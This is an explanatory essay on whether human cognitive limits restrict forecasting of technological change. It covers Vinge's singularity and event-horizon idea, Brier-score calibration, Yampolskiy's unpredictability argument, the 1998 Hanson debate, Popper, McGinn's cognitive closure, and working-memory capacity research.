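# Human cognitive limits and the forecasting of technological change

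## The claim that human brains limit what can be foreseen

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies will exist, when they will arrive and how they will change people's lives. A forecast can fail because the outcome was not yet settled when it was made, because the forecaster lacked the decisive facts, or because the forecaster had the facts but could not work out where they led. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, proposed a radical version of the third reason. He argued that people can foresee technology while they are the ones creating it, but that they will be unable to foresee the future once minds greater than human ones take over that work.

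The claim matters most for transformative change, meaning technological change large enough to alter how most people live and work, as the industrial revolution did. It has two independent parts. The first is that humans can work out only so much about the future, however good their information. The second is that progress would run faster if human brains no longer drove it, so the amount of change people can foresee would span fewer years.

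### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

Discussions of this claim usually start with a sentence from an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, about technology that was advancing ever faster and seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam put none of this in quotation marks and did not say which of the two men used the phrase. The sentence describes a break in human affairs and concerns people's ability to predict them only by extension.

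Von Neumann's 1955 article for Fortune, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, is better evidence of what he thought about foresight. He wrote that even small technological changes transform political and social relationships, that these transformations are "not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses about them are wrong. He based this on experience. He did not attribute the errors to the brain, and the passage does not mention superhuman minds.

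According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, the earliest known use of the word in Vernor Vinge's sense is in a short piece he published in the magazine Omni in January 1983. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". As evidence, he cited the trouble science-fiction writers were having. He argued that they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

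Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected people to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He named the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had run into it first, and that more and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their fantasies millions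 of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached a future they could not know.

This testimony from novelists about what they can imagine deserves some weight, since few people spend as long trying to picture future technology in detail. But a novelist has to portray a whole world that readers can follow, while a forecaster may have to answer only one question and may answer it with a probability. The wall could be real for novelists even if forecasters can still answer many single questions.

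Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. For him, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, he said the reason was that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

It is less clear how strong Vinge meant the claim to be. In a 1995 Wired interview, held in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called things past the singularity "completely unknowable". Three years later the economist Robin Hanson gathered a set of commentaries on the idea. Several attacked the word "unknowable", and Vinge replied with the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He had wanted the term "singularity"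 partly to convey a horizon for prediction, by analogy with the place in a mathematical model where a smooth, simple description fails and a more complicated one has to take over, though nothing had to become infinite. He admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Yet Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, returned to the stronger language, saying that later events were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm" and that long-term thinking therefore became impractical almost by definition.

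"Less understandable" is a matter of degree, so we can ask how much forecasting accuracy falls and how far ahead, but if an event is "completely unknowable", there is nothing to measure until it has happened.

Vinge's 2007 talk also describes a second, more ordinary limit. He cited what he called Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially with time, and blamed the speed of technological progress together with the failure of "merely human minds to keep up". This limit doesn't require superhuman intelligence, only results that accumulate faster than anyone can read them. Ulam reports that von Neumann had made a similar complaint, regretting in one of his last articles that no single brain could by then have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. If this limit exists, it already operates, and researchers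 can look for it among living people.

### Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion

By the 2000s, "singularity" had come to cover several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The school called accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, makes the core claim that human intuitions about change are linear. People expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, but technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.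 In this school's view, the human weakness is a mistaken intuition that people can correct by using a graph.

Vinge advocates the event horizon thesis, which claims that the future becomes unpredictable to humans once minds smarter than theirs exist. Its core claim is that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for the last hundred thousand years and their brains produced all social and technological progress, but technology will shortly improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind from anything before. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of IBM's computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. The thesis concludes that the future after the creation of such minds is absolutely unpredictable, but the logic of this last step is open to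 dispute.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Yudkowsky counted himself among the idea's supporters. Its core claim is that intelligence creates technology, which then improves intelligence in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produce minds vastly more powerful than ours before reaching physical limits.

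Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Under the strong form of accelerating change, a forecaster could extend Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099, even if smarter-than-human machines appear before then. The event horizon's strong claim rules out any such prediction, because it would require outguessing a superior mind. The explosion's strong claim implies that progress would be far faster than the curve shows. It also predicts a steep climb to superintelligence during the period in which, on the event horizon thesis, nobody can predict anything, so at most one of the three strong claims can be right.

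Every trend a forecaster can extrapolate comes from a period in which human minds did all the inventing, and nothing in the record shows that these trends will continue if another kind of mind takes over. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion usually drawn from it, that humans would be unable to do the reasoning even with ample evidence. The doubt comes from a shortage of evidence, which would limit any forecaster with the same records, however clever. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in the literature. One was the prediction horizon, which he tied to "our current limited knowledge and experience". That also seems to describe a lack of evidence more than a lack of brainpower. Vinge's phrase about discarding our models fits both readings.

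### Scoring a forecast

Telling the two apart requires forecasts that can be scored, and Ulam's memoir shows why casual ones are not enough. Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but it did not. Ulam suspected that his friend took too rational a view of history. That may be right, but "extremely likely" does not give a specific probability, and even an event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten.

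A probability forecast gives the chance of each possible answer to a question that will have a definite answer by a stated date. The forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it is about. Calibration is the match, over many forecasts, between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a 75 per cent chance happen about three quarters of the time. In Kolassa's worked example of 64 forecasts, nine of the twelve events given a 75 per cent chance happened, which is perfect calibration, but so did two of the eight given no chance. Good calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. In the same example 30 of the 64 events happened, so a forecaster who said "47 per cent" every time would have been almost exactly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events were more likely.

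The most widely used single measure comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened, and lower is better. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, used it for a tournament on world politics and gave this example. A forecaster puts 75 per cent on one of two outcomes, and that outcome occurs. Reality counts as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other, so the score is

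(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the other outcome had occurred, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. On a two-outcome question, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5 whatever happens, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2, the worst possible score. Many researchers use a version that runs from 0 to 1 and counts only the first of the two squares. On that scale the forecast above scores 0.0625, so scores from two studies can be compared directly only if both use the same version.

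The score is also "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of the event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score on the 0-to-2 scale is 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)². The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero only when p equals q.

### Three sources of error and a test for one of them

Those two terms help separate the sources of forecast error. If an event has a 75 per cent chance given everything anyone could find out today, the first term is 0.375, and no forecaster can expect to do better. This limit is the predictability ceiling, the best accuracy that any forecaster, human or not, could reach with the information available at the time. Some writers who doubt that superhuman intelligence would bring much advantage rely on a ceiling of this sort. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development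 of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites two, Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that the complexity of the environment limits prediction.

Two people can both forecast 50 per cent for different reasons. One has missed news that raised the probability from 50 to 75 per cent, while the other has read the news but failed to see its bearing on the question. Both can expect the same score of 0.5, which is 0.125 worse than the ceiling. The first person lacks information, whereas the second has met a cognitive limit if no amount of further information would help. A cognitive limit is a bound on what a human mind can hold, take in or work out, and it would remain even if the person had all the relevant information.

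In practice, nobody knows q, and a poor average score may only mean that the questions were hard. One standard way of splitting the Brier score includes a term called "uncertainty" (0.249 in Kolassa's example, against a total score of 0.199 on the 0-to-1 scale). This term depends only on how often the events happened overall, so it doesn't measure how accurate forecasts could be. For example, whether the tide will be rising at a randomly chosen minute has nearly the highest possible uncertainty in this sense, yet a tide table answers the question almost perfectly.

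Mellers and colleagues treated cognitive ability, political knowledge and luck as rival explanations of success in their forecasting tournament. They measured the first two, among other things. Sceptics argue that in a "radically unpredictable world" forecasts are accurate only when events happen to match what people already thought. If so, nobody should stay ahead from one set of questions to the next.

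To test for a cognitive limit, researchers can hold the question and the information fixed, vary mental capacity, and see whether accuracy changes. If accuracy rises with capacity, limited capacity was part of what held it down. Information is hard to hold fixed because able people tend to read more and remember more of it, so differences in knowledge can easily be mistaken for differences in reasoning. A result that shows no change is also ambiguous, because accuracy may already have reached its ceiling, or the question may demand more capacity than anyone in the comparison had.

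Researchers can study such a limit in four ways, though none fully meets the conditions. They can measure capacity in the laboratory, such as how much a person can hold in working memory, the small store of items kept active during thought. They can compare forecasters of differing ability on the same questions. They can split forecast error into parts and estimate how much comes from missing information and how much from the way people handle the information they have. Or they can replace the human with a formula or a machine, give it the same data, and see how much of the error disappears. Only this last method can test capacity above the human range, which is what Vinge's strong claim is about.

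## Whether predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart

Nobody needs a superhuman mind in the laboratory to examine the strong version of the event horizon thesis, because it rests on an argument about chess. Yudkowsky put the argument into three sentences in 2007. With the step he left implicit, it runs as follows:

1. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level.
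2. Likewise, to know what a superhuman intelligence would do, you would have to be at least as intelligent as it is.
3. Once superhuman intelligences exist, their decisions will shape the future.
4. Humans will be less intelligent than they are, so humans cannot predict anything about that future.

The first step is nearly a truism, since anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play those moves and do as well as Deep Blue. The third is a guess about power, which we can grant for the sake of argument. But the first two steps are about single decisions, while the conclusion covers everything that results from them. The argument therefore needs another premise, that nobody can predict a result without predicting the decisions that produce it. Chess doesn't support that premise, because spectators often predict who will win without being able to predict the moves.

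### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claimed only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He accepted that statistical prediction could still do better than chance. The proof establishes that there is at least one decision a person cannot predict, but not whether that means one in two or one in a million. Even a beginner at chess can predict Deep Blue's reply when its queen has just been taken and it has only one sensible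 way to recapture. To measure unpredictability, Yampolskiy suggested Bayesian surprise, the difference between a predictor's beliefs before and after an observation. He added a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, but gave no measurements to support it.

The proof also treats "smarter" as a position on a single scale. The chess program Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position that people can judge easily and Stockfish misjudges. White has extra pieces but can't use them to win, so the game is a draw. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the draw under the fifty-move rule comes within range of its search. A person who knew this weakness could predict the mistake without being the better player. A system that is smarter than us overall might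 be predictable in the same way wherever it has weaknesses.

Tools are another way round the proof. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covers AI alignment, applies the idea only to predictions made "without machine aid", and only in domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses, because an adult can learn to play it perfectly and no machine can then find a better move. A reader of the entry asked whether we could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its computations on paper. In principle we could, but Deep Blue could search billions of positions, as the software developer Hal Finney noted in 1998, and a person checking one position a minute would need about 1,900 years for a single billion.

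The limit here is clearly cognitive, because the person has all the relevant information, the program and the position, and still can't work out the move in time. But a second computer running the same program could produce the move in minutes, and its owner would need no skill at chess. This method would be harder to use on a machine acting in the open world, because the copy would need to receive everything the original was going to see and hear.

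The proof does not depend on anything specific to the human brain, and it works just as well for a beginner and a grandmaster as for a person and a superintelligence. People of ordinary ability have always lived among people whose best decisions they could not have worked out themselves. If that made the future unknowable, it would always have been unknowable to most people.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

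Suppose Deep Blue is playing an ordinary club player and has 20 legal moves. A spectator with no idea which it will choose can give each a 5 per cent chance. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that this forecast is guaranteed to be well calibrated. It is still nearly worthless, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.95² + 19 × 0.05² = 0.95 whichever move Deep Blue makes. If the same spectator gives Deep Blue a 99 per cent chance of winning, and it wins, that forecast scores 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002.

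Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" to describe how, as a program gets stronger, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where they will lead. The entry rejects the view that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves".

A spectator can forecast the result of Deep Blue's game much better than the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the spectator's own probabilities for Deep Blue. The spectator's forecast for any single turn is the same for both players, yet the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue plays a move that looked unlikely, the spectator should suppose that it has found something good and raise their estimate of its chances. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably blundered. The spectator knows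 that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win, and a list of move probabilities doesn't include that fact. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play, so it would have no such gap between the two kinds of forecast. The spectator's cognitive limits therefore make the forecast of the moves worse but barely affect the forecast of the result.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but you can confidently predict that it will reach the airport, even without knowing where in the city you started. To predict this, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there, and knows the roads.

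When the essay was later reposted on the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter objected that none of this requires intelligence. Anyone can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads, even though nobody can predict a single toss. The objection is correct, and it shows that results can be predictable for two different reasons. Errors cancel out over many coin tosses, whereas the driver notices a wrong turn and corrects it. A forecaster who relies on errors cancelling out needs many fairly independent events, but doesn't need to know anything about anyone's goals. Totals can therefore be predictable even when nobody can foresee the individual decisions behind them.

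Yampolskiy cites a related result from physics against the more sweeping versions of his own thesis. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The detailed behaviour of some of these systems is "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some such systems are still predictable at a coarser scale, where a simpler automaton reproduces the large-scale behaviour without the small details.

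Predicting an outcome takes more than knowing what each side wants. Everyone knew that Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov were both trying to win. Kasparov won their 1996 match 4–2, according to a reader's correction to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, and Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. A spectator could have predicted either one's victory over a club player much more confidently than the results of these matches. If several future superhuman systems have conflicting aims and similar strength, the outcome of their contest may be as hard to predict as their individual moves.

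A forecaster may also not know the smarter mind's goal. Chess has rules that define winning, but nothing comparable specifies the aims of a mind that does not exist yet. Arbital argues that some inferences are still possible. If we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, we could guess that they carried electrical power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. We may therefore be surer of a clever agent's methods than of its purposes. But predicting that it will gather and use energy efficiently tells us little about how people will live. The main obstacle is a lack of information about what the agent wants, and a more intelligent forecaster with no more evidence about its goals would face it too.

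### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about Vinge's idea ranged too widely for anyone to examine it properly. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on it in 1998, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each of them, and from 6 to 20 September they argued with anyone else who joined in on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists.

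The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among those who objected to "unknowable". In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he gave examples of what he thought people could predict with reasonable confidence. A superintelligence would start to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. And since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that its most likely creators would hold and predict that the world would settle into a state that satisfied one of those values.

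The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and replied that we could at least exclude some futures. Special relativity, for instance, gives strong reasons to think that no technology will ever send signals faster than light. He also pointed out that physicists proved in 1982, using only facts about quantum mechanics available since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can evidently discover what a future technology will be unable to do long before they can describe it. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal that humans could state, and whose success they could measure objectively, might be attainable, but he agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were not.

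These examples are enough to refute the claim that the future is "completely unknowable", but some are stronger than others. Nielsen's exclusions rest on tested physics and don't depend on what anyone wants. Bostrom's sphere assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand, and his list of values assumes that its creators would succeed in giving it the values they intended. Nobody can check yet whether any of these forecasts are right. Nielsen wasn't sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people would want to know about.

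Hanson wanted the disagreement stated in terms that a forecaster could use. In July 1998, before the formal discussion, he pointed out that predicting gets harder the further ahead you look, whatever date you start from. To say that prediction fails beyond a special date is a much stronger claim. In another message, Hanson asked whether his correspondent was making a claim about how any forecasts Hanson made that day about 2098 would turn out on average.

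Hanson also disputed Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhumans with goldfish facing humans. He argued that a creature with human-level thought can understand higher levels at least generally, if slowly, whereas goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a "mental block" and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down analysis. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, though his intuition went the other way. He had even come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman creature would be no deeper than a human mind, but would make decisions with the help of extraordinarily good "intuition" from vast processing outside its awareness. As for the fans, he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that in a slow transition doing so would be a matter of life and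 death.

In response to the common claim that we will understand posthumans no better than insects understand us, Finney argued that insects don't understand anything, so the fair question is whether their simple model of the world works when humans are part of it. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who would try to catch them, and lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive close to us. These insects cannot predict a conversation or an election, but they cope with the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. This offers some reassurance about predicting simple regularities in a smarter mind's behaviour, but less about predicting rare events. An ant colony may cope with people for years without being able to foresee somebody building a road over it.

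Early in the discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson found it hard to object to that wording and turned to the timing. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce a world we can barely imagine, but Vinge was suggesting that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, which might themselves be only decades away. When Vinge repeated his two points on 16 September, Hanson gave up. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast those changes would be. The restated claim is easier to believe than the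 original, but partly because it is much weaker, and it leaves open which forecasts would get worse and by how much.

A year earlier, another member of the list had defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) objected that this definition makes the Singularity relative to an observer at a particular moment. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the Singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He thought it clearer to call the limit of prediction "the horizon" and to keep "singularity" for the acceleration itself, which doesn't depend on the observer.

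Vinge agreed in 1998 that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change on the scale of the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also thought "horizon" implied that the same person would still be there after crossing it, which he doubted. He did not think we would naturally describe an embryo's development into a child as the embryo reaching a new horizon. These are reasons to expect a large change, but they do not refute Bostrom's point. Two forecasters with different knowledge can have different horizons on the same day, and one forecaster's horizon can move as evidence comes in.

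### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable whether or not superhuman minds ever exist. His argument appears in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that social science can discover laws that reveal the course of history. He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

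Popper's argument depends mostly on the claim that, if knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. He considered this a matter of logic. He held that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor could get the answer only by doing the work, and by then it would be too late to call the answer a prediction. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society of interacting predictors.

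James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. Anyone who had correctly predicted the double helix in full detail in 1950, with good grounds, would have discovered it then. But a forecaster who knew nothing about its shape could still have estimated the probability that somebody would find the structure by 1960, and could have expected the discovery to matter for the study of heredity. People similarly forecast the cost of a technology without knowing which inventions will make it cheaper. Popper's argument rules out forecasts of a discovery's content much more firmly than forecasts of its date or its effects. The separation isn't perfect, since some effects depend on exactly what is discovered. Popper allowed for social predictions, such as an economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

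The argument applies to calculating machines as well as scientists, so it doesn't support the idea that human brains are the obstacle. A superhuman mind also couldn't state its own next discovery before making it. It might foresee what slower humans were about to discover, but only by discovering it first. How much its extra intelligence would help depends on the subject. In mathematics, the axioms already settle many questions that nobody has answered, so a faster or deeper mind could answer them without new evidence. In biology or materials science, someone may have to run an experiment first, and until then extra intelligence can only improve the guess.

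### Concepts that human minds might be unable to form

So far, human forecasters have been able to understand the answer once someone supplies it. A chess player who failed to foresee a brilliant move can often see why it works after studying the game. Forecasters would face a more serious limit if some ideas were beyond human understanding even after a patient explanation.

The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this possibility precisely in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, humans can grasp some things that monkeys cannot, and McGinn saw no reason why the series should end with humans. He argued that we are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, although that property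 is natural. He did not apply the idea to technological forecasting.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He used the example to separate "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that merely runs faster, from a stronger kind that would think thoughts we cannot. More time would let us compute Deep Blue's moves by hand, because we are only too slow, but Vinge's point is that it would not give the dog human insight.

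The usual reply is that people, unlike dogs, have general-purpose ways of extending their minds. Writing lets us follow arguments too long to remember. Mathematics lets physicists calculate with spaces of many dimensions that none of them can picture. Instruments convert radio waves and X-rays into images we can see. People also divide up the work of understanding. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, had heard it said that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He argued that companies, linked by language, money, writing and law, already make things that no single mind can grasp, and that in this sense the Singularity had happened long ago. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *What Will Big Brains Do?*, also called the idea of an impenetrable horizon probably wrong, partly because we already have experience of intelligences greater than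 or different from our own.

This reply is stronger against the comparison with dogs than against McGinn's definition. A notebook adds memory, a computer adds speed and a telescope adds information, but none of these obviously gives its user a new way of forming concepts. Mathematics comes closest, since people have used it to define ideas that everyday experience would never have suggested. But even a long run of successes would not show that humans can understand every idea. Nobody can confirm the opposite view by producing an idea that humans cannunderstand, because a human would have to understand the idea to check the example. Failure to understand something so far is weak evidence that humans cannot understand it, since people once did not understand most of what schools now teach.

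One argument for closure appeals to history. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital which says that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the options available in the twentieth, and which questions why we should think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This is a good reason not to be confident about what is physically possible. But it is evidence against closure, as the passage partly acknowledges, because everyone involved was a biological *Homo sapiens*. People in the tenth century lacked a thousand years of discoveries rather than a better kind of brain, and a child born then could presumably have learned modern physics if someone had been there to teach it.

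Even if we cannot understand some concepts, we may be able to forecast their consequences. A dog has no idea what a job is, but it can learn what time its owner comes home. A person who could never understand how a new machine worked could still record how often it succeeded, what it cost and how quickly it spread. Forecasting is harder when the forecaster cannot describe the outcome at all, because they cannot pose a question about it. The best they could do is assign some probability to "none of the above", based on how often earlier lists of possibilities left out what actually happened.

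## Limits on what a person can hold in mind and take in

A forecaster can understand every concept in a question and still be unable to think about all of them together. This limit is easier to study than the conceptual closure McGinn described, because an experimenter can set a task with familiar parts and add more until people fail. Researchers have measured how many items people can keep in mind, how many variables they can relate to one another, and how fast they can take in information and act on it.

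Home batteries, which store electricity for later use, show how such limits could affect a forecast. Suppose the share of homes that will have one depends on five factors: the battery's price, whether electricity prices vary by time of day, whether the home has solar panels, how much the utility pays for surplus solar power, and how often the power fails. These factors interact, so the effect of one depends on the others. A cheap battery saves little money if electricity costs the same all day, unless the home has solar panels. Even with panels, storing solar power is hardly worthwhile if the utility pays full price for it, unless the power often fails.

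### From seven items to four

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) compared three kinds of task in which people seemed to manage about seven things. In the first, they heard one tone at a time and sorted it by pitch, and could use only five to nine categories effectively. In the second, they repeated a list of unrelated words or digits in order, and most adults managed about seven. In the third, they judged the number of objects in a small group without counting. Miller suspected that the agreement was a coincidence.

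Miller expressed the first limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and his figure of about 2.5 bits per judgement corresponds to roughly six equally likely categories. Bits didn't work for lists, because people remember nearly as many words as digits, even though a random digit carries about 3.3 bits and a word drawn from a thousand carries about 10. Miller therefore counted "chunks", units that mean something to the person remembering them. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) gives the example of the nine letters FBICIAUSA, which become three chunks for anyone who recognises FBI, CIA and USA.

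Chunking is also the main reason the estimate later fell. Someone who repeats seven digits correctly may have held seven separate items, or may have joined some of them together or silently rehearsed the start of the list. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that made grouping or rehearsal difficult and concluded that the underlying limit averages about four chunks. Some experimenters flashed up a large array of items too briefly for people to group them. Others had people repeat a single word aloud while the list was playing, so that they could not rehearse it. Cowan and a colleague, Chen, later had people repeat "the" in this way, and they remembered about three units, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had already learned to associate.

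In an email to Cowan in 2000, Miller wrote that he had already known in 1954 that people could keep track of only about four items in a continuously running list. He thought people reached seven by combining the items they had rehearsed from the start of a list with the last few, which they could still "hear". But he was "stuck with 7" because of the results on judging tones.

The British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a report on a meeting in November 2024, still gives three to five as the number of separate things adults can hold in mind. Psychologists disagree about what this figure measures. Some think working memory has a fixed number of places, while others think people spread a limited resource more thinly as items are added. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare Cowan's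 model with a rival that has seven units. Capacity also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites results ranging from about eight digits to one or two shaded cubes.

The battery forecaster must remember the state of each of the five factors, which is harder than remembering their names. Five factors may therefore be further over the limit than they seem. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that as word lists grew longer, people mostly made mistakes by confusing one word on the list with another, and very rarely by choosing a word that was not on it. He concluded that the limit applies to the links between items and their places. A forecaster could similarly remember that one factor was favourable and another was not, but mix up which was which.

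Forecasters also need to store intermediate results while they work. Cowan excluded such tasks from his estimate because storage and processing compete for the same capacity. In one such task, people must compare each item in a series with the one a fixed number of places earlier, which is hard even when that number is three. The practical capacity for a mental forecast is therefore probably below four.

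A forecaster can reduce the five items to three by combining the battery price, the hourly prices and the grid payment into the payback time, the number of years a battery takes to pay for itself. This loses no information if households respond to those three factors only through the payback time, and if the forecaster calculates it separately for homes with and without solar panels. A vague chunk such as "the economics look good" would also save space, but it would hide cases where a high grid payment makes a cheap battery pointless.

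### Variables that people must consider together

Counting the items people can hold in mind does not measure how well they can reason about the relations between those items. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of those relations. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, said in a university press release (1998) that people who make mistakes from overload typically have all the knowledge and skills they need but too much information to integrate in a single decision. Such overload is very close to the definition of a cognitive limit, because more information would not help.

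Halford and three colleagues tested the idea in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). In each problem, participants saw a bar graph of made-up data on an everyday topic, together with a verbal description, and chose the wording that made the description match the graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience interpreting this type of data.

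One topic was cakes. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, the graph shows a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. The interaction is three-way if the gap between the carrot and chocolate preferences depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Each variable had two values, so a three-way problem needed 8 bars. The same design requires 16 bars for a four-way problem and 32 for a five-way one.

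More bars could make a problem harder just because there is more to look at, so Halford's team compared one three-way problem with two separate two-way problems that used the same total of 8 bars and about the same amount of text. They controlled the comparison between three-way and four-way problems in a similar way. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that people can process about four variables together at most. According to the University of Queensland (2005), participants' confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex.

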